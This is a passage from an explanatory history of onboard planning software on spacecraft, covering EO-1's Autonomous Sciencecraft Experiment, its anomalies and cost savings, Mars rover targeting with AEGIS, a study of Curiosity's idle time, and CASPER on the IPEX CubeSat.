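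| Retargeting | Choose the next image according to the onboard analysis, at least once within 48 hours | 17 March, 29 April, 7, 12 and 14 May |

These dates come from the flight log. NASA JPL's summary table lists 25 March as a successful retargeting and omits 14 May, but the log marks the 25 March retargeting as unsuccessful because cloud covered the whole image. Both sources list five successes.

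The 20 passes came from 11 test runs, because most runs counted towards two experiments. Two other runs, on 1 and 7 April, failed completely. In two February tests, which did not count, planning software on the ground chose the target from cloud forecasts and CASPER took the picture.

In the first retargeting test, on 17 March, EO-1 photographed the Great Sand Dunes in Colorado, checked the picture for cloud and then targeted Port-au-Prince. Later tests used a lake in Wisconsin, sea ice in the Canadian Arctic and Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica.

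For data editing, the software had to be able to delete images, but deleting a real image would have destroyed the evidence needed to check the decision. In the cloud test, the team therefore scheduled a dummy activity where the deletion would have happened. The satellite sent down the full image with a record of ASE's decision, so scientists could check the decision against the image. In another version, ASE sent a summary of the interesting area in at most 20 kilobytes, the amount that operators could guarantee to receive at every contact.

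Some of the deletion tests were easy for the software to get right. On 25 March, EO-1 imaged a Wisconsin lake to see whether it was frozen, but the program that decided whether to delete the image looked for hot spots. As expected, it found none. A test like this shows that a negative result leads to a deletion, but gives little evidence of how often the software would delete an image that scientists wanted. The agreement did not set a maximum error rate for ASE.

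### What flight revealed that the testbeds had not

The January flights agreed closely with the rehearsals, except that the instruments received the command to start recording several seconds after SCL sent it. Because each image took eight seconds to record, the delay could lose much of the scene. The testbeds had not shown the delay because they used a program in place of the instruments. After several flights confirmed it, the team changed SCL's model to send the command earlier by the measured amount.

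The estimated run times for the image analysis were also wrong. The team had timed the programs on Linux workstations, which were far faster than the satellite, and had no real recorder on the ground to supply the data. CASPER's model therefore used a best guess for each program's run time, which the team replaced with measured times after the flights.

The testbed could also raise false alarms. In rehearsals for sending engineering data to the ground, a command from ASE made the testbed's copy of the main computer restart, which had never happened in flight. The engineers found that ordinary ground commands caused the same restart on the testbed, decided that the testbed was at fault, and went ahead with the flight test, which succeeded.

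On 1 April, SCL wrongly recorded the band stripping as a failure. The stripping had worked, but a bug in the flight software's clock code made SCL stop waiting for confirmation too early. CASPER had already committed to the first analysis program, which was due immediately afterwards, and could no longer remove it from the plan. SCL blocked the program because its precondition was not met. CASPER did remove a second analysis, which was still an hour away.

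NASA JPL takes this as evidence that the layers kept the satellite safe, and both layers did respond correctly to the information they had. But they relied on a single entry in SCL's database, which was wrong. The error led to the loss of an experiment, which is much less serious than losing the satellite. The report suggests checking several entries before declaring a failure.

Six days later, the recorder's processor restarted during an analysis, after operators sent a routine command to reset some counters. ASE was sending far more commands through the recorder's software than its designers had planned for, and a buffer overflowed. ASE was out of use for several days. The rehearsals had missed the problem because nobody had sent ordinary operator commands to the testbed while ASE was running.

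SCL, one of the safety layers, also made fewer checks in flight than designed. It was meant to check the satellite before each command, confirm that the command had arrived, and check again once it should have taken effect. Telemetry reached SCL at varying rates, sometimes too slowly for all three checks, so the team left out several of them for commands that had to go out at an exact moment. NASA JPL acknowledges that in those cases SCL lost its ability to issue "safe" commands and sent them much as the original timed sequence would have. JPL's summary nevertheless credits ASE with "triple redundant safety checks". For the most time-critical commands, safety depended largely on correct planning by CASPER and on the satellite's own fault protection.

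## EO-1: the onboard planner in routine use, 2004 to 2017

ASE passed its last validation test in May 2004, which fulfilled its team's agreement with NASA. According to NASA JPL, nobody had intended the experiment to take over round-the-clock operations. But the team believed that no future project manager would fly the software based on an experiment alone, so it kept running ASE well beyond the required tests.

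NASA JPL dates EO-1's adoption of ASE as its primary operations system to November 2004 in one passage and to January 2005, when round-the-clock use began, in another. The most likely explanation is that the mission switched its daily planning to ASE in November and ran it continuously from January. This fits the report's list of anomalies, where the entry for 15 November already describes operators sending CASPER a new file of goals every day.

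By April 2005, ASE had still run for no more than three weeks without a break, according to Chien, Sherwood and colleagues in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*. Operators shut it down at least twice in the first half of 2005 to look for faults, and flew the satellite from the ground in the meantime.

### A second planner on the ground

CASPER took over only part of the work. *Mission Operations with Autonomy*, by Rabideau, Chien and colleagues, describes the old routine. Each week the science and engineering teams met with a representative of the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS), which managed image requests, to settle the list of scenes. A mission planner then scheduled every turn of the satellite and every adjustment of its reaction wheels. A scheduling program flagged conflicts, but the planner had to resolve them by hand. Each day's commands were sent up the day before,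 and changing them once they were onboard was usually not worth the risk.

In the new routine, much of the mission planner's work went to ASPEN, the ground-based planning software from which JPL had built CASPER. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, in *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*, compare the two routines step by step. The main changes were these:

| Task | Before ASE | With ASE |
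|---|---|---|
| Rank the requested targets | People | People |
| Choose the targets that fit | People | ASPEN, on the ground |
| Schedule downlinks, turns and wheel adjustments | People | ASPEN, on the ground |
| Work out the detailed timed plan | Ground staff | CASPER, onboard |
| Revise the plan during the day | Ground staff, rarely | CASPER, onboard |
| Decide whether to take a follow-up image | People, usually at the next weekly meeting | Image-analysis software, onboard |
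| Plan engine burns to maintain the orbit | Flight dynamics team | Flight dynamics team, in a time slot that ASPEN reserved |

Because ASPEN and CASPER were versions of the same planner, operators on the ground could roughly predict what the satellite would do before they sent up its goals. On an ordinary day, CASPER needed to make few changes to the predicted schedule. Onboard replanning mattered more when the satellite's state differed from the prediction, when a request arrived late, or when the image analysis found something.

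Some of the flexibility that the team credited to ASE came from planning on the ground. In 2005 hardware faults disabled two ground stations, in Svalbard and Alaska, that together normally handled over half of EO-1's contacts. The team used the automated planning software to build new schedules within hours.

### One week of operations

The week's planning began with a list from the USGS of which targets EO-1 would pass over and on which orbits. Scientists at JPL added their own requests. The White Sands Complex, which managed the ground stations, sent a schedule of radio contacts, and engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center predicted the satellite's path. People then ranked the targets.

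Many targets came into view on each 90-minute orbit, but EO-1 could photograph only one or two. ASPEN picked the highest-ranked scenes that fit within the satellite's limits. It then predicted when the recorder, which held about nine full-resolution images, would fill up, and added downlinks and deletions to make room. It also scheduled the reaction wheels to be spinning before each group of scenes, because a wheel that changes direction during imaging can shake the satellite.

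A typical week had over 100 observations and 50 radio contacts. The weekly scheduling meeting continued. For observations that the ASE scientists had chosen, a web-based tool managed a trial run on a testbed before the goals went to the operators. People still reviewed the choice of scenes and could rehearse the plan, but they did not approve the timed list of activities that CASPER then built.

CASPER could take a whole week of goals at once, but engineers could predict the orbit well only about a day ahead, so operators sent a file each day with the next day's scenes and contacts. By June 2005, according to Sherwood, Chien and colleagues in *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, CASPER kept the later days only in outline, which the version flown in early 2004 had not done. As observations finished, it removed them and added detail to later ones. Each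 observation took about eight minutes to plan, or roughly two hours of computing for an average day.

Reordering scenes onboard was difficult because the commands for a turn depended on where the satellite was already pointing. The team therefore had EO-1 turn back to point straight down after every scene. Each turn to a scene then started from the same position, so the values that ground software had calculated stayed valid whatever the order of the scenes. The rule added some unnecessary turns.

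Late requests also became easier. Under the old routine, ground staff could change a target one to three days ahead, but only with a lot of manual work. With ASE, scientists routinely made requests two days ahead. When CASPER loaded the file, it ignored any activity due to start within 40 minutes, because it needed time to resolve conflicts a new activity might cause.

After the images came down, ground software processed the telemetry, filed the results and emailed the people concerned. Chien and colleagues write that this took much more work than they had expected, because the team had to identify the minimum information needed to show what ASE was doing and then get it to the right people automatically.

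The paper describes how the team gradually came to monitor ASE less closely. At first the team monitored every detail of ASE's behaviour. Later it monitored ASE much as it would a conventional mission, and by mid-2005 it was moving towards "lights out" operations, which need few or no people on shift. The paper gives no dates for these changes, and inspection of individual plans seems to have ended gradually. By early 2006 goal files were being uploaded automatically and the mission had cut its weekend staff, so some daily plans must have run with very little human attention.

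### Booking a picture before the event

A conditional request, such as one to photograph a volcano again if the first image showed fresh lava, needed three places in the week's schedule: one for the first image, one for copying the image data into memory for analysis, and one for the second image. NASA JPL explains what the schedulers did when one of the three places was not available.

- If there was no room for the first image, they rejected the whole request.
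- If there was no time to copy the data, they scheduled the first image as an ordinary picture.
- If the second image clashed with a downlink or would overfill the recorder, they kept the first image and dropped the analysis.

The schedulers could have dropped the whole request in the last two cases as well, but they had found that other scenes did not always fill the gaps, so they preferred to keep the first image. A scientist who had asked for a volcano to be monitored might therefore get only one image.

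The schedulers therefore had to set aside time and recorder space for the second image before anyone knew whether there was any lava. These conditional requests were a small part of ASE's work. Between the validation tests and 8 August 2005, ASE made about 2,700 image acquisitions and about 300 retargetings, which together seem to account for the "over 3,000" autonomous acquisitions that the project reported. About nine in ten were pictures that people or ASPEN had already selected. ASE had edited image data onboard, by discarding or summarising it, only 107 times.

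### Anomalies up to July 2005

NASA JPL counts about 25 anomalies by July 2005, over some 22 months of flight, and says that four of them led to lost scenes. It sorts the anomalies into four types. The most common was a modelling error, in which CASPER's or SCL's model of the satellite was wrong. The others were software bugs, operator errors and hardware faults. Hardware faults were rare, and the team chose not to concentrate on detecting them, although it added a newer version of Livingstone, Remote Agent's diagnosis program, in September 2004.

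The report describes 14 of the anomalies. Four happened before the end of validation, including the processor reset of November 2003 and the buffer overflow of April 2004. The other ten were as follows:

| Date | Type | What happened | Lasting fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2004 | Model | SCL refused to start a downlink because of a voltage reading that was valid only once the transmitter was on | Removed the check |
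| 11 August 2004 | Model | The recorder stopped a couple of seconds before the instruments did | Scheduled the stop command later |
| 15 November 2004 | Operator | Two procedures used different memory addresses, so CASPER read random data as its goals | Merged the procedures and generated them automatically |
| 1 December 2004 | Operator | Part of a late request fell inside the 40-minute limit, and CASPER removed the scene | Set a deadline for sending each goal file |
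| 6 December 2004 | Operator | Planners gave two scenes the same recorder file number, so the second failed | Added an automatic check for duplicates |
| 31 January 2005 | Model | CASPER deleted a radio contact after operators had used the transmitter by hand | Removed the rule behind the conflict |
| 7 February 2005 | Software | An image summary overwrote CASPER's memory, and the recorder's processor restarted | Corrected the memory address |
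| 21 February 2005 | Model | CASPER kept deleting scenes, and 11 were lost | Patched the scheduling code |
| 2 May 2005 | Software | A ground procedure deleted the goal file while CASPER was reading it, and CASPER stopped | Changed the procedure |
| 19 June 2005 | Model | CASPER opened the instrument covers without a plan to close them, then deleted later scenes | Patched the scheduling code |

Some of these faults were harmless because of how CASPER or SCL responded. When CASPER received the random data in November, it went back to its current plan and removed anything the bad file had added. When SCL kept the downlink from starting in July, it also kept the recorder from being erased, since the images had not yet reached the ground. Operators noticed that the downlink had not begun, started it themselves and got the data.

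In January 2005, CASPER removed a planned contact because it reacted too soon to a conflict. Operators had made an unscheduled contact and switched on the transmitter by hand. CASPER's model did not allow the transmitter to be turned on when it was already on, so the next planned contact, which would turn it on, appeared impossible and CASPER removed it. The operators then switched the transmitter off, which made the contact possible again, but CASPER did not put it back because it was too close to its start time. The team considered making CASPER wait before resolving distant conflicts, but that feature was still experimental. They deleted the transmitter rule instead, having decided that this posed no risk to the satellite.

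The most serious fault began on 21 February, when CASPER resolved a conflict between two overlapping scenes in a way that left the satellite in an abnormal state. That state conflicted with every later scene, and CASPER had no activity for returning the satellite to normal, so it resolved each conflict by deleting the scene. Operators found out only when expected images did not arrive during ground contacts. They shut ASE down and replayed its telemetry until they found the cause.

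The team patched the scheduling code in February to prevent a repeat, but the patch evidently did not cover every way the repair could go wrong. In June, two overlapping scenes again left the satellite in an abnormal state, this time with its instrument covers open. CASPER had deleted the later scenes but kept the commands to turn the satellite back towards Earth. SCL could not make that turn with the covers open, so it closed them and then turned the satellite. This returned EO-1 to a state in which CASPER could schedule scenes again.

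### New releases and the decision to restart

Anomalies were generally more frequent after a new release of the software. Chien and colleagues uploaded four versions in about 18 months of operation. Each major release took three weeks to upload and several days to check, during which the mission lost observing time. The team tested everything it could in the early versions, but with later ones it found that this took months and revealed few problems, so it began to test mainly what had changed.

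The fault of 7 February came from a new program that summarised volcano images. The team did not find the error in ground tests because the testbeds had no real recorder. The fault in May came from newly released ground software, so the clustering was not limited to code on the satellite.

When a problem appeared in flight, the team could ask operators to work around it, patch the software, or wait for the next release. Workarounds limited what the mission could do and gave operators more chances to make mistakes, while a patch could introduce a new bug. Errors in a model were easier to fix than errors in code, because the team only had to upload a small file and restart ASE.

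The team also had to decide when to trust ASE again after an unexplained failure. After the memory fault, which Chien and colleagues date to January rather than February 2005, the JPL developers and the EO-1 operators agreed to analyse the telemetry, try to reproduce the fault on a testbed, and examine all the code that was new in the release. If they had not found the cause within two weeks, they would restart ASE anyway. The operations team proposed this, having by then seen about a year of autonomous operations and 800 autonomously acquired images. The team could not reproduce the fault, but found it by going through the new features.

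The team had set a similar deadline after the reset of November 2003. It gave itself three weeks to find the cause, and planned a test over a ground station so that it could watch live telemetry if the reset happened again. It found the cause after two and a half weeks. Neither deadline ran out, so the team never had to restart ASE with a serious fault unexplained.

Satellite operators rarely press for a restart. Chien and colleagues attribute this to years of close work between JPL and Goddard, including long stays by JPL staff with the operations team. They also report that some developers became more averse to risk over time, so much so that the operators were often more willing than those developers to try the software.

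NASA JPL argues that 25 anomalies is not many for this length of time, because many were minor and the software had never had the full testing that operational software normally gets. The 11 scenes lost in February were well under one percent of the more than 3,000 autonomous acquisitions. But the report has no comparable count from the years when people wrote EO-1's sequences, so it cannot show whether ASE was more or less reliable than they were. The listed anomalies led to lost images and contacts and took up staff time, but none damaged the satellite.

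### What the mission saved

In an August 2005 report, NASA JPL put EO-1's operating cost at $3.6 million in the 2005 fiscal year and $1.6 million in 2006, and attributed about $1 million of the annual saving to ASE. It credited the figures to Dan Mandl, the EO-1 mission manager. The 2006 fiscal year had not yet begun, so the $1.6 million was still a budget or a forecast.

The team's other papers give different totals. The *Operational Lessons Learned* paper, from June 2005, has costs falling from $2.5 million to $1.0 million a year through ASE and the automation of the ground system. The later comparison by Sherwood and colleagues is the most detailed:

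| Work | Without ASE | With ASE | Annual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission planning and command sequences | $800,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Planning observations | $1,140,000 | $720,000 | $420,000 |
| Total | $1,940,000 | $920,000 | $1,020,000 |

The flight operations team estimated the cost of each job with and without ASE, using actual spending where it could. From October 2005 to February 2006 the mission stayed within the lower budget and met its science targets. These results are better evidence than a forecast, but the costs without ASE were partly estimated, and the team had an interest in the result.

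Onboard planning also cannot account for all of the saving. ASPEN did much of the selection and scheduling on the ground, and a mission could have automated that work while still sending up timed commands. The comparison leaves out development costs, which NASA's New Millennium Program paid. Three new testbeds alone cost several hundred thousand dollars.

The much larger claim that ASE could save $113 million over five years is hard to take seriously. Most of that figure comes from using image prices to value EO-1's ordinary output at $2.4 million a year, then assuming that ASE made the output ten times as valuable. The assumption rests on a measured reduction in data from a set of volcano, ice and flood cases, where ASE would send down 837 megabytes instead of 97,350, a factor of 116. A smaller download saves time on the radio link, but that doesn't mean anyone would pay ten times as much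 for the results.

### Requests from other satellites and ground sensors

EO-1 could photograph a small area in detail but was poor at finding events, because each image covered a strip less than eight kilometres wide. From 2003 the team linked it to instruments that watched much larger areas, in a network called a sensorweb. *An Autonomous Earth-Observing Sensorweb* (Chien, Cichy and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a volcano erupting in a remote part of the South Atlantic.

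The alerts came from many sources. Two other NASA satellites, Terra and Aqua, supplied maps of active fires. The Dartmouth Flood Observatory published flood warnings based on satellite data, and weather satellites could report a hot volcano within an hour. Instruments in Hawaii measured tilt, gas and earthquakes around Kilauea, and a research station in Wisconsin supplied temperatures that indicated when lakes were freezing.

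Ground software converted these alerts to a common format and compared them with rules scientists had written. For Kilauea, which is often active, a scientist might require several tracking systems to report activity with high confidence. For a quieter volcano, such as Piton de la Fournaise, one uncertain alert might be enough. If the alerts met a rule, the software created an observation request, ASPEN fitted it into the schedule, and the request went up to the satellite.

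CASPER could still reject the request. It had more recent information about the satellite's resources than ASPEN did, and the onboard image analysis might have added observations not yet reported to the ground. By 2006 the sensorweb had triggered over 700 observations, more than the roughly 400 follow-ups ASE had triggered by analysing its own images.

Chien (2006) calls ASE the mission's primary operations software, and Sherwood (2007) describes it as still flying. EO-1 kept using its onboard planner until NASA ended the mission in 2017. The detailed anomaly list stops in June 2005 and the cost comparison in early 2006, so both cover only about the first year of more than twelve years of routine use. For the later years, the main evidence that operators trusted the planner is that they kept using it.

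## Mars rovers before Perseverance: proposals refused and autonomy accepted

By 2007, CASPER had been planning EO-1's days for at least two years. Engineers at JPL, which also ran NASA's Mars rovers, had written it. A 2007 proposal would have put CASPER on the two Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, along with AEGIS, a program that picks rocks for a rover's instruments to study. Only AEGIS was approved. Curiosity's engineers evaluated an onboard scheduler early in the mission's design but did not adopt it.

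Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) report both decisions in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, a talk by members of the team behind Perseverance's planner. They mention each decision in one line without giving a reason, so the explanations below are inferences from the circumstances.

For most of the Mars Exploration Rovers mission, operators built their plans with MAPGen, a ground tool with an automated planner inside it, so a general distrust of planning software seems unlikely. But people checked MAPGen's plans before sending them to the rover, and CASPER would have removed that check.

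Limited computing power may have counted against CASPER on Spirit and Opportunity, whose computers were older and slower than Curiosity's. It is a weaker explanation for Curiosity, which has the same type of processor as Perseverance, running at the same speed. But Perseverance's planner saves computing time by never backtracking, and the people who evaluated a scheduler for Curiosity may have had in mind one that needed more computation.

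Risk probably mattered more. EO-1's managers could take a chance partly because the satellite had already met its goals. But Spirit and Opportunity had met theirs too. NASA had designed them for three months of work, and by 2007 they were in their fourth year on Mars, so having met its goals was evidently not enough for a mission to take the risk. More can also go wrong in a rover's day. EO-1 repeated much the same observation about a hundred times a week, while a rover drives, moves an arm and warms its motors, and what it can do next depends on where it stopped.

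The rover teams may also have seen little to gain. Much of EO-1's saving came from automating work on the ground, but CASPER would not have chosen a rover's targets or written and checked its commands, which is how a rover team spends its shift. The figures that JPL engineers later used to argue for onboard scheduling date from 2016. EO-1 had shown that a planner could run a satellite for years without damaging it, but it gave much less evidence of how useful one would be on a rover.

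### How a master sequence runs a sol

Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity all used a master sequence, which wakes the rover, shuts it down, and starts smaller sequences called sub-masters. Each sub-master runs one block of related work, such as taking pictures before a drive, by starting the sequences for the individual activities.

Gaines and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Curiosity's plan for sol 780. The new master took over at 10:00, when the morning radio window closed. It started routine engineering work and, in parallel, the heaters for the camera mast. A science block followed. ChemCam, an instrument that vaporises spots of rock with a laser to measure their composition, examined one target, and the mast cameras photographed the target and its surroundings. The rover then drove, stopping on the way to take pictures. It photographed its new position, sent its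 data to an orbiter and went to sleep. The same master woke it at 02:45 for more observations and handed over to the next master at 10:00.

After a block, the team reserves margin for activities that run a little long, then cleanup time, when the master sequence stops anything still running and returns the instruments to a known state. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, cleanup on the rovers before Perseverance stopped every running sequence except the master, which made it hard to overlap blocks.

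A master sequence also lists times without the conditions that determine them. People and ground software check those conditions before uplink, so giving a rover a scheduler required writing them in a form the scheduler could use.

Curiosity could still make some decisions within a block. During a drive on sol 963, its navigation software classified a large rock as a hazard and stopped the rover early. Drivers could also use observation tables to have the rover pause and take pictures when a condition was met. On sol 787 they asked for pictures every 5.9 metres, at most twice, on a stretch of about 12 metres. The wheels slipped, so the rover fell short of the second stop and never took the second set.

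### Choosing a rock inside an approved slot

The rover missions did accept AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science), software that addressed the wait for targets after a drive. A scheduler would not have addressed this wait, during which the team cannot aim a narrow instrument such as ChemCam at a specific target.

Before AEGIS, Curiosity's team sometimes fired ChemCam in a fixed direction that it knew to be safe for the instrument and the rover, which it called blind targeting. The team did this four times during the Pahrump Hills campaign, hitting rock twice and soil mixed with grains or pebbles twice.

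With AEGIS, the work after a drive goes roughly as follows. The onboard steps come from *Automating Science on Mars*, by two AEGIS engineers, Francis and Estlin (2018).

1. The ground team puts an AEGIS observation in the plan, and scientists set the criteria for a good target.
2. The rover photographs its surroundings, and AEGIS looks for rocks and other geological features in the image.
3. AEGIS ranks the features by the scientists' criteria and selects from the top of the list.
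4. The rover points ChemCam at the selected target and takes the measurement at once.

AEGIS can also refine the aim at a target people have chosen, as Francis, Estlin and colleagues note in *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument*. This helps with veins and other very small features, which ChemCam had missed more than once during the Marias Pass campaign.

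AEGIS has more freedom to choose targets than ASE, the software on EO-1, which could choose only among scenes that people had already listed. But AEGIS has no control over the schedule. The ground team decides whether and when it runs and which instrument it points, and it cannot move the next drive or drop another observation to make room for a promising rock. A poor choice by AEGIS wastes one observation, while a scheduler's error can affect everything after it. On EO-1 in February 2005, CASPER resolved one conflict badly and went on to delete 11 scenes. This difference would be a good reason to approve AEGIS and refuse a scheduler, but there is no record that the people who decided in 2007 reasoned this way.

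AEGIS came into use on Opportunity in 2010 and on Curiosity in May 2016, nearly four years after Curiosity landed. The space.com article *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets* counts 54 uses on Curiosity between 13 May 2016 and 7 April 2017, or about one every six days.

The main measurement of AEGIS's accuracy comes from *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017). Over the last 2.5 kilometres of driving that the paper covers, through terrain new to the rover, AEGIS selected the most desired type of material more than 93 percent of the time, compared with an expected figure of about 24 percent without intelligent targeting. Every observation produced a usable chemical measurement. According to JPL's *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science*, some of the rocks AEGIS chose had unusually high levels of chlorine or silica, which helped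 the team decide what to study the next day.

The 24 percent is an estimate for aiming without looking, so the comparison shows that AEGIS did far better than a blind shot, but not how it compares with a geologist who has seen the pictures. The people who built and deployed AEGIS also led the paper, but their result is fairly easy to check, since scientists can look at the image afterwards and see whether the laser hit the kind of rock they had asked for. A scheduler is harder to check, because they would have to work out what else the rover could have done that day.

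### The 2016 study of Curiosity's lost time

AEGIS filled some of the time after drives, but the master sequence still fixed the rest of the day. The 2016 JPL study of Curiosity by Gaines and colleagues measured how much of the day the rover left unused. It covered 67 sols in three campaigns, all before Curiosity began using AEGIS.

The researchers used each sol's plan, reports and telemetry to compare the predicted use of computer time, energy and data with the actual use. Energy was the hardest to compare because the rover reports only its total load, so they used a statistical model that adjusted the predicted load of each activity to fit the measured total. They also interviewed 13 scientists and engineers about what helped and hindered their work.

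| Campaign | Sols | Estimated extra activity the rover could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Pahrump Hills | 19 | 72 hours |
| Artist's Drive | 24 | 62 hours |
| Marias Pass | 24 | 70 hours |

The estimates count both the time the rover was awake without doing productive work and the electricity its generator produced that its batteries could not store. Together these come to about three hours a sol. A better schedule could have recovered at most that much, because someone would still have had to choose targets to fill the time.

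The rover spent some of this time awake because the master sequence kept it on until the planned shutdown. In single-sol plans, the team predicted that the computer would be on for 635 minutes a sol, and it was on for 611, four percent less. Heating predictions were much further off. At Pahrump Hills, the team predicted 11 hours of warming up motors and cameras, and the rover needed four.

Parjan and Gaines cite this study for their figure of a 28 percent average under-run. That seems at odds with the study's own account of Pahrump Hills, where Gaines and colleagues judged the predicted durations fairly good and traced most of the extra idle time to margin and cleanup. The two would be consistent if the 28 percent is how far whole blocks fell short of all the time the team had set aside for them. *Embedding a Scheduler in Execution for a Planetary Rover* (Chi, Chien and colleagues, 2018)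 offers some support for this reading. Its model was built from the study's sub-master data, which describes blocks, and activities in the model ended 32 percent early on average.

If that reading is right, better predictions would not have recovered most of the extra time, because the team had added it on purpose to protect later activities. Software that could detect when a block had finished and start the next one could have recovered time while keeping that protection. This is the study's best argument for an onboard scheduler.

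The study's main conclusion, however, was that the rover's dependence on people for choosing targets and planning drives was perhaps the largest obstacle to productivity. A shorter version, *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017), reports that 41 percent of Curiosity's sols were restricted. The next obstacle was extra drives over difficult ground. A scheduler would not have fixed either problem, and AEGIS fixed only part of the first. One suggestion from the interviews, to let the rover add activities when it had resources to spare, did point towards onboard planning.

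The three campaigns also left out winter, when heating takes much of a rover's power. Energy did not limit the team in any of them, so the study could not show what a rover would gain by sleeping earlier in that season.

The study was linked to the next rover partly through Gaines, who led the research project behind it. He was also a deputy lead engineer for the flight software of Mars 2020, the mission that carried Perseverance, according to his biography in the programme of the *10th International Workshop on Planning and Scheduling for Space*. Chi and colleagues used the Curiosity durations to simulate days on the new rover, including short, medium and long drives, and to see how much earlier a scheduler could finish the work. Even a scheduler that took no time to run could not use some early finishes, because the next activity might need a motor that was still warming up, its allowed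 window might not have opened, or a longer parallel activity might set the end of the day anyway.

Parjan and Gaines later used the 28 percent figure to explain why Perseverance needed an onboard planner. But work on that planner and its ground tools began in 2016, the year the study came out, so the study probably strengthened a case JPL engineers were already making.

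## Small satellites: onboard planning where a failure costs less

JPL's engineers had meanwhile put planners on CubeSats, small satellites that are much cheaper than a Mars rover and are built from standard cubes ten centimetres on a side. IPEX (Intelligent Payload Experiment), launched in December 2013, used one cube, and ASTERIA, a small space telescope released from the International Space Station in November 2017, used six.

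If the cost of a failure were the main obstacle to onboard planning, these satellites should have had more freedom than EO-1, and earlier in their missions. IPEX partly fits that expectation, but ASTERIA doesn't. ASTERIA's planner had less freedom in 2019 than CASPER had on EO-1 in 2004, even though ASTERIA had finished its main mission.

### IPEX and its 14 months with CASPER

NASA used IPEX to test software for HyspIRI, a proposed Earth-observing mission. *Flight Validating the Proposed HypIRI Intelligent Payload Module* (Chien, Doubleday and colleagues, 2014) reports that HyspIRI's instruments would collect about five terabytes a day. That is roughly 460 megabits a second, but the broadcast link for urgent data would carry only about ten, so onboard software would have to decide which data to process and send first.

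More than 40 students worked on IPEX, most of the hardware came from California Polytechnic State University, and the five cameras were mobile-phone parts. The satellite's only purpose was to test autonomy, so if planning had failed, NASA would have lost the experiment but no other science. A bad plan could also damage IPEX in fewer ways than it could damage EO-1. Magnets kept IPEX steady in the Earth's magnetic field, and it could not turn to face a target, so CASPER had no turns to plan.

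*Onboard Autonomy on the Intelligent Payload EXperiment (IPEX) Cubesat Mission* (Chien, Doubleday and colleagues, 2014) describes how the ground and the satellite shared the planning. People used a web-based tool to request pictures of particular places, and a ground program called CLASP matched the requests to the predicted orbit. ASPEN, the ground planner that EO-1's operators also used, then built a baseline schedule for several days, including radio contacts, pictures and image processing. Onboard, CASPER used the same constraints and changed the schedule when an activity took longer, used more power or produced a larger file than expected.

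CASPER could also add work to the plan. An early check scored each picture on whether it showed the Earth or empty space, and dropping the empty ones freed computing time and energy. If the image analysis found something of interest, it could request a follow-up picture. When the satellite was idle, another program requested filler pictures at low priority.

CASPER could delete old data that IPEX was unlikely ever to send down, to make room for new pictures. Operators could configure this behaviour. The EO-1 team had been more careful, using a dummy activity in its cloud test.

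Operators on the ground still limited CASPER to taking and processing pictures within time windows they sent it. Electrical noise from the cameras or the second processor made it harder for IPEX to receive commands from Earth, and the windows left the radio free of this interference the rest of the time. When the batteries ran low, CASPER also kept the second processor off until they had recharged to a set level.

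### How the IPEX team tested it

The team first flew the hardware and software on two balloons, in July and December 2012. The balloons reached about 31 kilometres, and the software scheduled and ran hundreds of activities. *Onboard Mission Planning on the Intelligent Payload Experiment (IPEX) Cubesat Mission* (Chien, Doubleday and colleagues, 2013) reports that in early 2013 the team was running the software for long periods and adding safeguards against deadlock, the fault that had stalled Remote Agent. The team also had to change processors before launch because the planned one was delayed.

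To test the planner, the team mostly ran scenarios, as the EO-1 team had. In *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, Reich and Chien (2025) judged that approach insufficient for Perseverance, which is more complex and operates in a less predictable environment.

Checking the results in flight was harder because the radio sent only 9,600 bits a second. At one byte per pixel, a full picture would have taken more than 40 minutes to send. IPEX therefore processed the same image on both of its processors and compared checksums, short numbers calculated from each result. It also processed images stored onboard whose correct checksums engineers already knew. Matching checksums show that the satellite did the calculation correctly, but not that the answer is useful. One image classifier, trained on only four balloon pictures, was over 95 percent accurate on two sample scenes but failed on dark terrain and sun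 glare, as its designers had expected.

### What IPEX did with its freedom

IPEX met its main mission goals in January 2014, less than two months after launch. EO-1 had been in orbit for almost three years before CASPER first commanded it. But IPEX used a planner that had already flown for a decade, so the lower stakes were not the only reason it moved faster.

By the time of the 2014 slides, IPEX had fulfilled 398 imaging requests. In 260 of them it used stored pictures, which leaves 138 that it took itself. The slides also break down the requests by origin:

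| Origin of the request | Number |
|---|---|
| Follow-up to something found in an earlier image | 94 |
| Filler when the satellite was idle | 42 |
| Place chosen by people on the ground | 3 |

These add up to 139, almost exactly the number of pictures taken, so the satellite's own software appears to have generated the requests for nearly all of them. The mission had not planned this. Chien and colleagues attribute the low number of ground requests to problems with the uplink.

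The same problems would have made it harder for operators to intervene. A veto sent by radio works only if the satellite receives it, so operators controlled the satellite largely through the priorities, imaging windows and battery limits they had loaded in advance. The 2013 and 2014 papers describe no equivalent of EO-1's software bridge, which let operators run the planner while blocking its commands. They do describe a separate part of the flight software that could run timed commands, and a system that restarted the main programs if they stopped.

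Reich and Chien give 14 months for CASPER's time on IPEX, which matches the length of the whole flight. *Onboard Autonomy on the Intelligent Payload Experiment CubeSat Mission* (Chien, Doubleday and colleagues, 2017) dates the flight from December 2013 through January 2015. The planner was probably not in charge throughout, since the team had counted just over 40 days of autonomous operations by April 2014. The 2014 accounts also have no log of planning errors like the one the EO-1 team kept. IPEX is therefore good evidence that a planner can run on a very small satellite, but weaker evidence of how often the planner made mistakes.

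### MEXEC on ASTERIA

JPL and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed ASTERIA, a satellite that measured the brightness of stars, for a 90-day mission. After it met its goals, NASA extended the mission three times. In the third extension, JPL used the satellite to test new technology in orbit, including MEXEC (Multi-mission Executive), a planner and executive that JPL wrote for many kinds of spacecraft. A failure would have meant losing only an ageing satellite, but other experiments were also waiting to use it.

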